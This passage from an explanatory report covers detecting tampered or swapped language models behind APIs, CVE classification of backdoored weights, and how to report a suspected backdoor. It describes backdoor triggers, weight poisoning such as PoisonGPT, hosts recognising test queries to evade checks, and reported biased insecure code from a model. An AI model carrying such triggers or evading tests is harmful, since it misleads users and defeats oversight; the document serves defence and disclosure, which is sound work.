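They then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new chips or serving software. One of the 37 changes was probably harmless, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed.

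A more sensitive test also detects more benign changes, so log probability tracking is best used to decide when to run a fuller test. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned the log probabilities this tracking needs.

B3IT, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the model's output text. It uses the variation at temperature zero that prevents exact comparisons. For some prompts, which Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, and the model sometimes answers with one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the weights will usually break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. To find border inputs, the tester sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. This search found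 border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

One border input is not enough for a reliable alarm. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore used up to five border inputs for each endpoint and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, they found changes at eight of 53 endpoints.

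Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight. The company had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a different model. It announced this update, but a program that kept requesting the old name would have received the new model's answers.

### Public checks of hosting companies

Developers of open models also have reason to check hosts, because a badly hosted copy can damage a model's reputation. Moonshot AI offers a public test, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, for companies that host its open model Kimi K2. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the tool sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. It focuses on tool calls, the structured commands that a model uses to operate other software, and measures whether the hosted model makes these calls in the same situations as Moonshot's and formats them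 correctly.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly a faithful copy can perform. On Moonshot's service, K2 made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests without a single formatting error. The author then ran Moonshot's published weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, and found the tool calling "broken". A user who saw only the answers might have suspected a substituted or sabotaged model, although the problem came from the serving set-up.

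Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a newer version of the tool that tests image questions and long maths problems as well as tool calls. The image questions reveal errors in how a host prepares pictures for the model, and the maths problems expose memory bugs and quantization losses that short tests miss. Moonshot lets hosts test new models before release and plans a public leaderboard.

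Moonshot also sells access to K2, so it is grading its competitors. But anyone can repeat the tool-calling test, and in the November 2025 results, the rival host Fireworks matched Moonshot's score of 100% for correctly formatted calls. The public prompts are a more serious weakness.

### When the host can recognize the test

All these tests work only if the host treats test queries like any others. A dishonest host could use the original model for queries it recognizes as tests and the altered model for the rest.

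*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for fingerprints, which are inputs chosen because a model's answers to them are likely to change if anyone alters the model. Fingerprints should let a tester detect tampering with very few queries, but Hoque and colleagues prove that the sensitivity that makes them useful also makes them recognizable.

Let Δ be the average probability that an alteration changes the answer to a fingerprint, minus the same probability for an ordinary input. The best possible method of telling fingerprints from ordinary inputs then has a balanced accuracy of at least

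(1 + |Δ|)/2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fingerprints that the host recognizes and the share of ordinary inputs that it does not mistake for fingerprints. Guessing gives 50%. With the SDBF fingerprinting method, the researchers' alterations changed the answers to 49.4% of fingerprints and 7.1% of ordinary inputs, so Δ is 0.423. The bound is (1 + 0.423)/2, or about 71%. A tester can lower the bound only by choosing less sensitive fingerprints.

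The bound is a minimum, and hosts can do much better. A method called SSF had a Δ of only 0.059, which guarantees the host a balanced accuracy of about 53%. In the experiments, a host that knew the tester was using SSF recognized 99.8% of its fingerprints, because the process of making them left other traces.

Fingerprints become less efficient than ordinary inputs when the host recognizes them and answers them with the original model. Suppose a tester wants a 95% chance of seeing at least ten changed answers. Fewer than 30 SDBF fingerprints are enough if the host answers every query with the altered model, but the tester needs at least 708,000 if the host recognizes them. In that case, the tester needs 2,589 fingerprints with the most efficient of the five methods tested, or 221 ordinary inputs.

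A host that had prepared for the wrong method could often still recognize the fingerprints. Three of the five methods make fingerprints in similar ways, and a host prepared for any one of them could recognize at least 95% of the fingerprints made by the other two. Fingerprints kept their advantage only in a few cases where the host had prepared for a very different method. In the case most favorable to the tester, 66 queries were enough. Hoque and colleagues also tried to design fingerprints that were harder to recognize, but the alterations then changed only 7.19% of the answers to them, hardly more than for ordinary inputs.

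The experiments used image classifiers that return only a label, so the query numbers don't apply directly to language models. But the bound doesn't depend on the inputs being images, and border inputs are also chosen for their sensitivity. A host could recognize the letter "x" sent every hour, or a prompt that Moonshot has published, without any statistics. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could give consistent answers only to monitoring queries, though they argue that being caught would do more damage than an undisclosed update.

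A tester who suspects deliberate deception should therefore use prompts that resemble the service's normal traffic, such as requests from their own past work. Model Equality Testing allows this, though it requires more queries. But ordinary prompts are unlikely to trigger a backdoor.

### Proving which model produced an answer

A cooperative host can provide stronger evidence than its answers alone. The simplest step is to make the answers repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and *The Unseen Variable* reports that all 1,000 answers in the Qwen experiment were identical with this software. A user with the same weights, hardware and software could check for an exact match instead of running a statistical test.

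Repeatable answers take longer to produce. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for the SGLang serving program, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. The user also needs the model's weights, so this check doesn't work on closed models.

Cryptography can make it possible to check a hosted model without access to its weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, the host proves that a particular model produced an answer without revealing anything else about the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports that the proof can take up to 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, so proving a 100-token answer could take 25 hours.

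Hardware attestation is faster. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the rest of the host's system can't alter. The processor signs a record of the software running there, and the user checks the signature. If the whole model ran inside the protected area, the user would know which weights produced the answer. But large models need more memory than one protected area usually has, and hosts often spread them across several machines.

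AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, gets around this by running the model on ordinary hardware and checking samples of the work afterwards:

1. The host divides the model's layers into blocks. As it produces an answer, it saves the values that pass from one block to the next and sends the client their hashes.
2. The client later chooses some blocks at random. The host can't know in advance which ones these will be.
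3. A protected area on the host's machines recomputes the chosen blocks and compares the results with the saved values, allowing for rounding. It tells the client only whether they match, so the weights stay secret.

If a host had falsified 5% of the blocks, checking 60 at random would expose it about 95% of the time. The host bears the overhead of hashing, storage and recomputation, which the paper describes as modest.

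AFTUNE requires the host's cooperation. The client also has to trust the processor's maker, because AFTUNE isn't designed to withstand attacks on the processor's protected area. The record must begin with exactly what the client sent. Otherwise a host could add its own system prompt before the client's input and still pass the audit, because the model would have processed the altered input correctly.

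Finally, the client needs a trustworthy hash of the model. For a closed model, the hash comes from the provider, so the audit can show that the provider used the model it committed to, but not that this model is free of backdoors. For an open model, the client can calculate the hash from the developer's published files. Anyone can also examine those files using weight comparisons and trigger searches that are impossible through an API.

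## Whether a tampered model is a vulnerability, malware or neither

Someone who finds an altered model needs a way to tell others which copy to avoid. Security teams publish two kinds of warning about ordinary software. Vulnerability records describe flaws in legitimate products, which users normally fix by updating. Malware listings identify programs made to do harm, which users block or delete. A tampered model is hard to classify because it is often a useful product with something harmful inside. Other altered models, such as a clumsy conversion, belong in neither list.

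### The CVE definition and two rules about malicious products

The main catalogue of vulnerabilities is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international programme that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own identifier. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), many of them software suppliers, assign the identifiers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The current version of the rules, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026.

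The programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means reading secrets, changing data or the way a system works, or stopping the system from working. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

Under this definition, it makes no difference whether somebody created the weakness on purpose. Intent matters only because of two further rules:

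- Under rule 4.1.7, CNAs must not treat "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability.
- Under rule 4.1.8, CNAs may treat a product as a vulnerability if someone has modified it to become malicious, for example by adding a backdoor.

The rules give no reason for the distinction, but it suits the catalogue's purpose. People who rely on a backdoored accounting program need to know which version is safe, whereas nobody relies on a password stealer for legitimate work.

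The word "may" in rule 4.1.8 leaves the decision to the CNA, so two CNAs could reach opposite decisions about the same backdoored model without breaking the rules.

The rule numbers have changed since 2024. In the 2024 version, which Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* (2024) quotes, rule 4.1.8 excluded malicious code and rule 4.1.9 covered modified products. An article from that year that cites 4.1.8 is therefore referring to the exclusion, but 4.1.8 is now the rule under which a tampered product can qualify.

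Several other rules affect models. A CNA can't refuse a record solely because the product is an AI system (4.2.3), but it should refuse one if the behaviour has no security impact (4.1.2). It must not assign identifiers to vulnerabilities built for education and research (4.2.18), which seems to exclude the backdoored models researchers make to test their detectors. A scanner's failure to catch a malicious file is not normally a vulnerability in the scanner, because CNAs should expect detection tools to be imperfect (4.1.6). If a CNA still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the problem under a shared name (4.4.3).

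### Precedents in ordinary software

A CVE record must give the type or cause of the vulnerability. CNAs usually do this by citing the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of flaw types maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit. The entry for planted code is *CWE-506 Embedded Malicious Code* (2006), which covers any product containing code that "appears to be malicious in nature". In autumn 2026, 555 CVE records cited it.

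Two of the best-known cases involved official releases. In 2017, attackers added malicious code to the genuine installer of CCleaner, a clean-up tool for Windows. In 2024, a developer who had spent about two years winning the trust of the maintainer of xz, a compression tool used across Linux, put a backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Both cases have CVE records. They resemble an official model trained on poisoned data, because a user who compared the download with the publisher's copy would have found no difference.

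The CCleaner and xz records identify the bad releases by version number, but a version number could not distinguish the bad copies of Rank Math SEO PRO, a plugin for WordPress websites. For about 11 hours on 15 and 16 October 2026, some downloads of version 3.0.123 contained malware that could steal passwords and maintain hidden access to the site, while other copies of that version were clean. The security company Wordfence, which assigned the identifier CVE-2026-111862, gave the exact period in its description and warned that the version number alone does not establish that a site is compromised. But the machine-readable part of the record lists version 3.0.123 as affected without qualification, so a tool that reads only that field will flag clean copies too.

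This problem would be worse for models. Files on a hub can change under the same name, and many models have no version number. A useful record would have to identify the bad files by their hashes. CPANSec, a security group for the Perl programming language, did this in September 2026 for two packages that contained malicious scripts disguised as certificate files. Its records list SHA-256 hashes for the packages and for the scripts inside them.

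The Perl records also suggest that CNAs don't always apply rule 4.1.7 strictly. CPANSec assigned identifiers to both packages, but it mentions no earlier, harmless version of either, and one of the records covers version 1.00. If somebody created the packages to spread malware, nobody "modified" a legitimate product, and another CNA could reasonably have refused to assign identifiers.

CWE-506 works well for a malicious script that comes with a model, but it is an awkward fit for a backdoor trained into the weights, because the weights contain no code. Most of the detection methods that MITRE lists, such as reviewing source code and disassembling programs, would have nothing to examine, though checking where the product came from, which is also on the list, could still help. A CNA could instead describe the cause in its own words, since the rules recommend a CWE entry but don't require one.

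### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE records usually shouldn't be issued for models. A model is a file of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it. That software, which is also the part developers can patch, controls who can query the model, what happens to its answers and whether loading the file can run a program.

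NVIDIA compares attacks on models with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's search box and the website passes them to the database. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the website, which didn't check the input. Similarly, a model that gives a bad answer to a cleverly written prompt is behaving as it was trained to, and the application around it should have restricted the prompt or checked the answer.

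NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should have a CVE:

1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

Every chat model is vulnerable to some jailbreaks, so a separate CVE record for each model would give users little they could act on. The same applies to attacks that copy a model by querying it many times, or that recover pieces of its training data. A pickle file can run malicious code when it is loaded, but users can remove that risk by converting the weights to a safer format, so NVIDIA would assign any CVE to the loading software.

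A backdoor is different because the answer to both questions can be yes. If a trigger makes a content filter approve prohibited material, the filter has failed, and only copies with those weights have the problem. Users can also replace the file with a clean one. NVIDIA accepts this and makes an exception for deliberate poisoning that puts a reproducible backdoor into specific weight files. It adds that checking where models and data came from is often a better way to handle even these cases.

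NVIDIA's exception is narrower than its reasoning supports. It covers backdoors that enter through poisoned training data, on the grounds that the resulting weights are a distinct object that people can track. But an attacker who edits finished weights, as Mithril Security did in its PoisonGPT demonstration, also produces a distinct file. NVIDIA lists "tampered weights" among the supply chain issues it would keep out of the CVE system, although rule 4.1.8 explicitly allows CNAs to record supply chain compromises.

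Supply chain checks also serve a different purpose from a public record. A signature can stop a user from installing a replaced file, but it can't warn someone who has already installed an unsigned copy, or a signed copy of a model whose training data was later found to be poisoned. The xz backdoor reached users through an official release, so they needed a public warning that named the bad versions.

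### The case for identifying models

Security companies have argued for treating AI problems more like software vulnerabilities. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* claims that AI-specific problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack CVE-like identifiers. This is plausible, since companies already use CVE identifiers to match reports with the products they run. But Zafran gives no measurement of the delay, and it sells security products, so it has an interest in a larger market for fixing AI flaws.

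Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* acknowledges that the existing system has worked well for more than two decades, but argues that AI breaks the assumptions it was built on. That argument could support either changing the CVE rules or setting up a separate system for AI.

The disagreement with NVIDIA is smaller than it looks for tampered models. An identifier is useful if its record lists which files are affected and what to do about them, and a record for a backdoored file can do both. For a general weakness such as susceptibility to jailbreaks, an identifier would at most help researchers refer to the same attack, and there may be no fix. Someone can therefore support CVE identifiers for backdoored weights without supporting them for every bad answer a model gives.

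The CVE Program has an AI Working Group, which Zafran says AI and vulnerability specialists formed in August 2024. The group surveyed its members about which AI cases should get identifiers, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". The group was also still trying to agree on basic terms, including the difference between a model and a system. Without that agreement, two people could both support a CVE for "the model" while one meant the weights and the other the whole chatbot.

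By 1 October 2025, the group had a draft playbook for organizations that release products containing AI. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the playbook was meant to clarify when AI vulnerabilities should get CVE identifiers, and it covered problems such as prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. The Board discussed publishing the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and members supported adding worked examples to the CVE website.

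The minutes contain nothing about backdoored weights, so they don't show whether the group would accept NVIDIA's exception. The list of changes in the August 2026 rules includes nothing specific to AI either. A CNA that receives a report about a backdoored model still has to apply the general rules.

CNAs can also set narrower policies for their own products. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers for important, exploitable vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but generally not for problems on its own servers. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other "model safety" issues involving behaviour or content, which it asks people to report through separate channels. This policy could either exclude or cover a backdoor in a model that OpenAI distributes, because the backdoor would be a behaviour of the model but could also compromise the integrity of software that OpenAI gave to users.

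### How many CVE records concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. He used a system of AI agents to sort them into three groups, with some agents criticizing the classifications that others proposed:

| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| Traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
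| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |

About two-thirds of the AI-related records therefore concerned ordinary software flaws in AI products. This fits NVIDIA's claim that most fixable problems are in the software around the model, although it could also mean that CNAs have been reluctant to assign identifiers to anything else. Maugeri uses "supply chain" for conventional flaws in the software that AI systems depend on, while NVIDIA's use of the term includes tampered weights and poisoned datasets.

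The adversarial group includes every kind of attack on a model's behaviour, so 670 is not a count of tampered models. Maugeri found that such records had become more common since 2024, but that some categories of attack were still poorly represented.

The small numbers are also sensitive to classification errors. If the system had mistakenly put 0.5% of the unrelated records in the adversarial group, it would have added about 630 false entries, almost as many as the whole group contains. The division between AI and non-AI records is probably roughly right, but the exact share of adversarial records is reliable only if the system made very few such mistakes.

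### What other schemes record

Several other schemes cover attacks on AI. Most of them classify kinds of attack or risk and don't identify a particular bad file, although people sometimes cite them as if they were alternatives to CVE.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, and an investigator can use it to describe how somebody poisoned a training set or altered a model. NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US standards body, classifies attacks on machine learning by features such as the attacker's goal and access. Maugeri used that taxonomy to sort the adversarial records into finer categories. OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists ten major risks for applications built on language models, including data and model poisoning. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has a taxonomy of AI failures at different stages of development and collects reports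 about individual systems.

Malicious-package lists are the closest equivalent to a malware listing for shared software. The Open Source Security Foundation maintains a public one, with identifiers that begin with "MAL", and some companies have their own. Mend, a software security company, explains in *Risks in AI Models* that it uses the prefix MSC for packages it has identified as malicious and WS for vulnerabilities that often have no CVE yet. The MSC identifiers usually have no direct connection to CVEs.

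| Scheme | What one entry describes | Possible entry for a backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A vulnerability in named products | The backdoor, with the affected files |
| CWE | A type of weakness | Embedded malicious code |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique used by attackers | Poisoning the training data |
| NIST AI 100-2 | A class of attack | Backdoor poisoning |
| OWASP's list | A risk that developers should plan for | Data and model poisoning |
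| AVID | A failure in an AI system | A report on how this model fails |
| Malicious-package list | A package that someone made or altered to do harm | The package to block |

One case can appear in several of these lists. A company could search for the CVE or package identifier to check whether it has the bad file, then use the ATLAS technique to look for similar attacks elsewhere. The category "data and model poisoning" alone would not identify which copy to delete.

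### Applying the rules to eight cases

The table below applies the CVE rules to eight kinds of case. The classifications are an interpretation of the rules, not decisions by the CVE Program or any CNA.

| Case | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model file runs malicious code when loaded | The file is malware; the loading software may have a vulnerability | Rule 4.1.7 excludes malicious code, but a loader that should have blocked it has a weakness of its own |
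| An attacker replaces a publisher's official weights with harmful ones | Vulnerability, if the CNA chooses | Someone has modified a product to become malicious (4.1.8) |
| Someone uploads a backdoored fine-tune under a look-alike name | Malicious package; possibly also a vulnerability | The genuine product is unaffected, and CNAs could disagree about whether 4.1.7 or 4.1.8 applies |
| A publisher unknowingly releases a model trained on poisoned data | Vulnerability, if the CNA chooses | The backdoor is in an official product, and NVIDIA's exception also covers it |
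| A fine-tune has no refusals and its label discloses this | Neither | The model does what its publisher advertises and breaks no security policy |
| A conversion makes a model less accurate | Usually neither | Poor quality alone has no security impact (4.1.2) |
| A host secretly runs a model at lower precision | Usually neither | The host may have misled its customers, but the change need not create a security weakness |
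| A model behaves dangerously under a certain condition, and nobody knows why | Vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it | The definition does not depend on who caused the weakness or whether they meant to |

When a model file runs malicious code on loading, whether this counts as a vulnerability depends largely on how the loading software is supposed to behave. The pickle format can run code by design, and its documentation includes a warning about this. CNAs may decide that a well-documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability (4.1.3.4). The case for a CVE is much stronger if a program has a "safe" mode that is supposed to block such code and a file bypasses it.

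The look-alike fine-tune is the least certain case because the two rules on malicious products support different answers. Its creator altered a legitimate model, which seems to fit rule 4.1.8. But the look-alike was harmful from the day it appeared, and nobody changed the original publisher's product. A malicious-package listing would describe it more naturally than a CVE and lead users to delete it. CPANSec's decisions on the Perl packages suggest that some CNAs would assign a CVE as well.

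PoisonGPT meets this description, but Mithril made it as a demonstration, so the rule against identifiers for research examples might exclude it. The model gave a false answer about the first person on the Moon, and a CNA could also decide that a wrong historical fact has no security impact. A backdoor that disables a content filter or makes a model write exploitable code would be easier to classify.

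Other people may already have fine-tuned and quantized a poisoned official release. When several products are vulnerable because they share the same code, CNAs must use one identifier for all of them (4.2.13). If CNAs treated weights as code under this rule, the original model and every copy that inherited the backdoor would share one identifier. Someone would still have to test the copies, since fine-tuning or quantization could have weakened the backdoor. Until then, the CNA could list their status as "unknown".

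A poor conversion or a secretly quantized hosted model could also be classified differently if the model is used for security. Lower precision in a story-writing service is a matter of quality and perhaps of honest advertising. If the same change makes a malware detector miss files that its supplier claims it will catch, a CNA could find a security impact. A hosted model could still get a CVE record, because the CVE Program has a special tag for products that exist only as hosted services. However, OpenAI's policy shows that a host acting as its own CNA may decline to assign one.

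A CNA can record a dangerous behaviour whose origin is unknown. It needs reasonable evidence that the vulnerability exists, but it doesn't have to show that somebody planted it. Under a provision added in August 2026, a CNA that can't yet determine the type or cause can publish the record without that information and add it later (5.1.7.1). People who disagree can dispute the record, and the CNA or the programme can mark it as "disputed" with an explanation. For example, if a phrase reliably made a coding model leave out password checks, a CNA could warn users while investigators were still examining whether the cause was sabotage or an accident of training.

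DeepSeek-R1's reported tendency to write less secure code for customers in Tibet would be harder to fit into a record. CrowdStrike reported a higher rate of flaws but no phrase that always produced one. NVIDIA would probably call this a statistical behaviour that developers should handle by reviewing the code the model writes. If one of those flaws ended up in a published program, it could get a CVE under the ordinary rules, whatever had caused R1 to write it.

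## Reporting a suspected case and responding to it

Suppose a software company runs a popular 4-bit conversion of an open coding model. One of its engineers notices that when a prompt mentions a certain payment service, the model usually leaves the password check out of the code it writes. The engineer doesn't know whether anyone planted the behaviour, or whether it came from the developer that trained the model, the converter who quantized it, or someone who got into the converter's account on the hub. A hosting company also sells access to the same conversion.

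### Preserving the evidence

The company can stop using the model at once. The engineer should then save the evidence before contacting anyone, because whoever controls the hub account can replace or delete the file.

| What to save | What it lets others check |
|---|---|
| The files themselves, and a hash of each one calculated from the company's own copy | Whether they are examining the same files |
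| The repository's address, revision number and download date | Whether someone has changed the files since |
| The software version, hardware and settings, including the system prompt, chat template and any adapter | Whether the company's own set-up causes the behaviour |
| The exact prompts, including those that had no effect | Which words or subjects matter |
| Every answer from repeated runs, good and bad | How often the behaviour occurs |
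| The full-precision model's answers to the same prompts | Whether the conversion differs from the original |

A report of a suspected case needs more than the model's name and version. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI problems and found that most ask only for the model's name or leave other details to a free-text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need to know how the reporter accessed the model, for example through a website, an API or another company's product. A report about a downloaded conversion needs still more detail, because many people may have converted the same model and a file can change under the same name, as happened in the November 2026 trojan case.

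The settings matter because a fault in the surrounding software can look like a fault in the model. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how reviewers reading the reports discovered that the organizers had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than expected. Participants couldn't see that the filter re-prompted the model with instructions to refuse, when it could have blocked the answer outright.

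The event's software also recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit only the failures. The engineer should keep the same kind of log.

### Finding which copy misbehaves

The engineer can narrow down the source by running the prompts on several copies, including a new conversion made from the developer's weights with the same recipe. Suppose each copy gives 50 answers to prompts that mention the payment service. The converter's file omits the password check in 46 of them, the full-precision model in three and the new conversion in two. The problem then almost certainly lies in something specific to the converter's file. Other results would point elsewhere:

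| Full-precision model | New conversion | Converter's file | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Abnormal | The converter's weights, recipe or chat template |
| Normal | Abnormal | Abnormal | Damage from quantization, or a backdoor in the original that quantization activates |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | Abnormal | The developer's weights |
| Normal | Normal | Normal, but the host's version is abnormal | The host's settings, or a different file on its servers |

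The company can use these patterns to tell whose help it needs and therefore where to send the report. None of them shows intent, and the engineer still needs to test placebo phrases and paraphrases to rule out an accidental association.

### Writing a report that someone will read

The people who receive such reports are short of time. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has raised its forecast for the year to about 66,000 CVE records, mainly because AI tools now find software flaws on their own. AI tools also produce false reports. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, permanently closed their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In March 2026,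 HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty for a similar reason.

*Refute-or-Promote* also describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some of them instructed to find fault with the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. An engineer who asks a chatbot whether the payment-service behaviour looks like a backdoor therefore learns very little until somebody reruns the prompts.

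In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on the problem. Stig Palmquist, a panellist, complained that long AI-generated reports make real findings harder to assess, and asked for the minimum needed to reproduce a problem. Software maintainers also want a proposed patch. The engineer can't supply one for a set of weights, but can supply a short script that downloads the file by revision, checks its hash and repeats the comparison. Another speaker, Jerry Gamblin, argued against treating the rising number of records as a catastrophe, since only a small fraction ever need urgent action. However, an urgent case may still have to wait in the same queue as the others.

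A report of one bad answer is unlikely to get past the first stage of review. The DEF CON participants submitted 200 reports, and the reviewers sent most of them back at that stage, usually because the report showed one example of a known weakness rather than a systematic flaw. They later offered $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a general failure. The small bounties kept people interested but also attracted many jailbreaks, which the reviewers excluded from the $50 tier after the first day. One security engineer was frustrated by these rules, then collected evidence of broader failures and earned $2,350. By the reviewers' standard, a report showing 46 failures in 50 answers, with a matched comparison, is a good one.

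### Whom to tell, and in what order

The engineer should usually tell the hub first, because only the hub can stop new downloads for everyone and preserve the repository's history. The engineer should next tell the converter, who may have an innocent explanation, such as an outdated chat template. After that, the engineer should tell the developer, who can confirm how the original behaves, and any host known to serve the file. If the evidence suggests deliberate tampering, it makes sense to wait until the hub has saved a copy before telling the converter.

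The AI companies' own reporting channels are of limited use here. According to the survey by Longpre and colleagues, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept reports only about their own systems, so none would cover a stranger's conversion of another company's model. The rules can be confusing even for their own systems. For example, Google lists four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three in its vulnerability programme. The survey also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

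A coordinator can help when several parties are involved. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated vulnerability reports since it opened in 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. It accepts reports about any supplier's products and is one of three channels in the survey that allow anonymous reports. It can also publish a warning when no CVE record exists. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a method for getting malware past Cylance's machine learning detector. CERT/CC published a note about the method, which never received a CVE identifier.

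If the company wants a CVE identifier, the CVE Program's rules give the first opportunity to assign it to the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose scope best fits the product (4.2.1.1). This is often the supplier, but the supplier of a converted file is whoever converted it, who is probably not a CNA. The original developer's scope may cover only its own releases. The request could then go to a security company that acts as a CNA for flaws it investigates, or to a CNA of last resort, which handles products that no other CNA covers.

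A CNA that isn't the supplier should make a reasonable effort to notify the supplier (4.3.2). A CNA of last resort may skip this step if the supplier isn't a CNA (2.4.3), so the engineer can't assume anyone else will tell the converter. However, if the host is a CNA and traces the fault to the developer's weights, it would have to notify the developer and let it assign the identifier if the developer is also a CNA (4.2.16.6). This assumes that the weights count as an "upstream dependency".

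Different rules could apply if an AI company's own tools found the problem. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial that lets leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they find in other people's products. The companies must have a person validate each finding, identify the product by its repository or download, and contact the supplier before going public. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the AI company can publish after 72 hours unless another CNA has already done so. The trial is meant for ordinary software flaws, but requiring each finding to identify a specific download would suit models well.

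### When the publisher is the suspect

Suspected cases are usually reported to the publisher first, on the assumption that it wants to fix the problem. But if the developer itself may have planted the behaviour, an early report gives it time to delete records or prepare a denial. In that case, the company should first have the hub or a coordinator preserve the files and repeat the test independently.

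Under the CVE rules, a developer that is the appropriate CNA gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier, even if the developer is itself under suspicion. But it can't block one indefinitely. Once the problem is public, if the developer refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organization that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within a further 72 hours (4.2.1.2). If the problem is still private and the developer denies that the problem is a vulnerability, the reporter has to use the dispute process (4.2.1.3), which leaves the developer in a stronger position.

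A developer also can't use a restrictive contract to keep the matter secret. Under a rule added in August 2026, a CNA loses its right to go first unless it offers a way to request an identifier without terms that obstruct the identifier's publication (3.2.4.2).

### Legal deadlines

An engineer who notices odd behaviour generally has no legal duty to report it to a public authority, but a company that sells software may have one. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents affecting their products. For an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.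 The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 2027.

The software company would count as a manufacturer if it had built the model into a product it sells in the EU. The 24-hour deadline would start when the company learned that somebody was exploiting the missing password checks, not when it found the behaviour in a test. A hobbyist who converts models for free would normally fall outside the Act, which covers products supplied commercially. It is less clear whether a weight file on its own counts as a product, because the Act defines software as computer code.

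Article 73 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. A general coding assistant would usually not be high-risk anyway.

Sending a report through a research website doesn't satisfy these duties. Longpre and colleagues state that their reporting tool, FLARE-AI, does not format reports for regulators.

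### Why coordinated disclosure fits badly

Security researchers normally practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They report a flaw privately, give the supplier time to fix it, and then publish the details. This has worked for some AI problems. Cattell and colleagues recount that researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

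The waiting period before public disclosure protects users while the supplier prepares a patch. A backdoored conversion may never get a patch, and users don't need one if they can switch to a clean copy. In that case, a long delay mainly exposes more people to the bad file. Under the CVE rules, CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists (4.2.7).

A patch also wouldn't reach every copy, because a downloaded model doesn't check for updates as an ordinary program can. It stays as it is until somebody deletes it, and other people may have fine-tuned it, merged it with another model or uploaded it under a new name. A hosted model, by contrast, can be replaced overnight, which can leave outsiders unable to reproduce the original problem.

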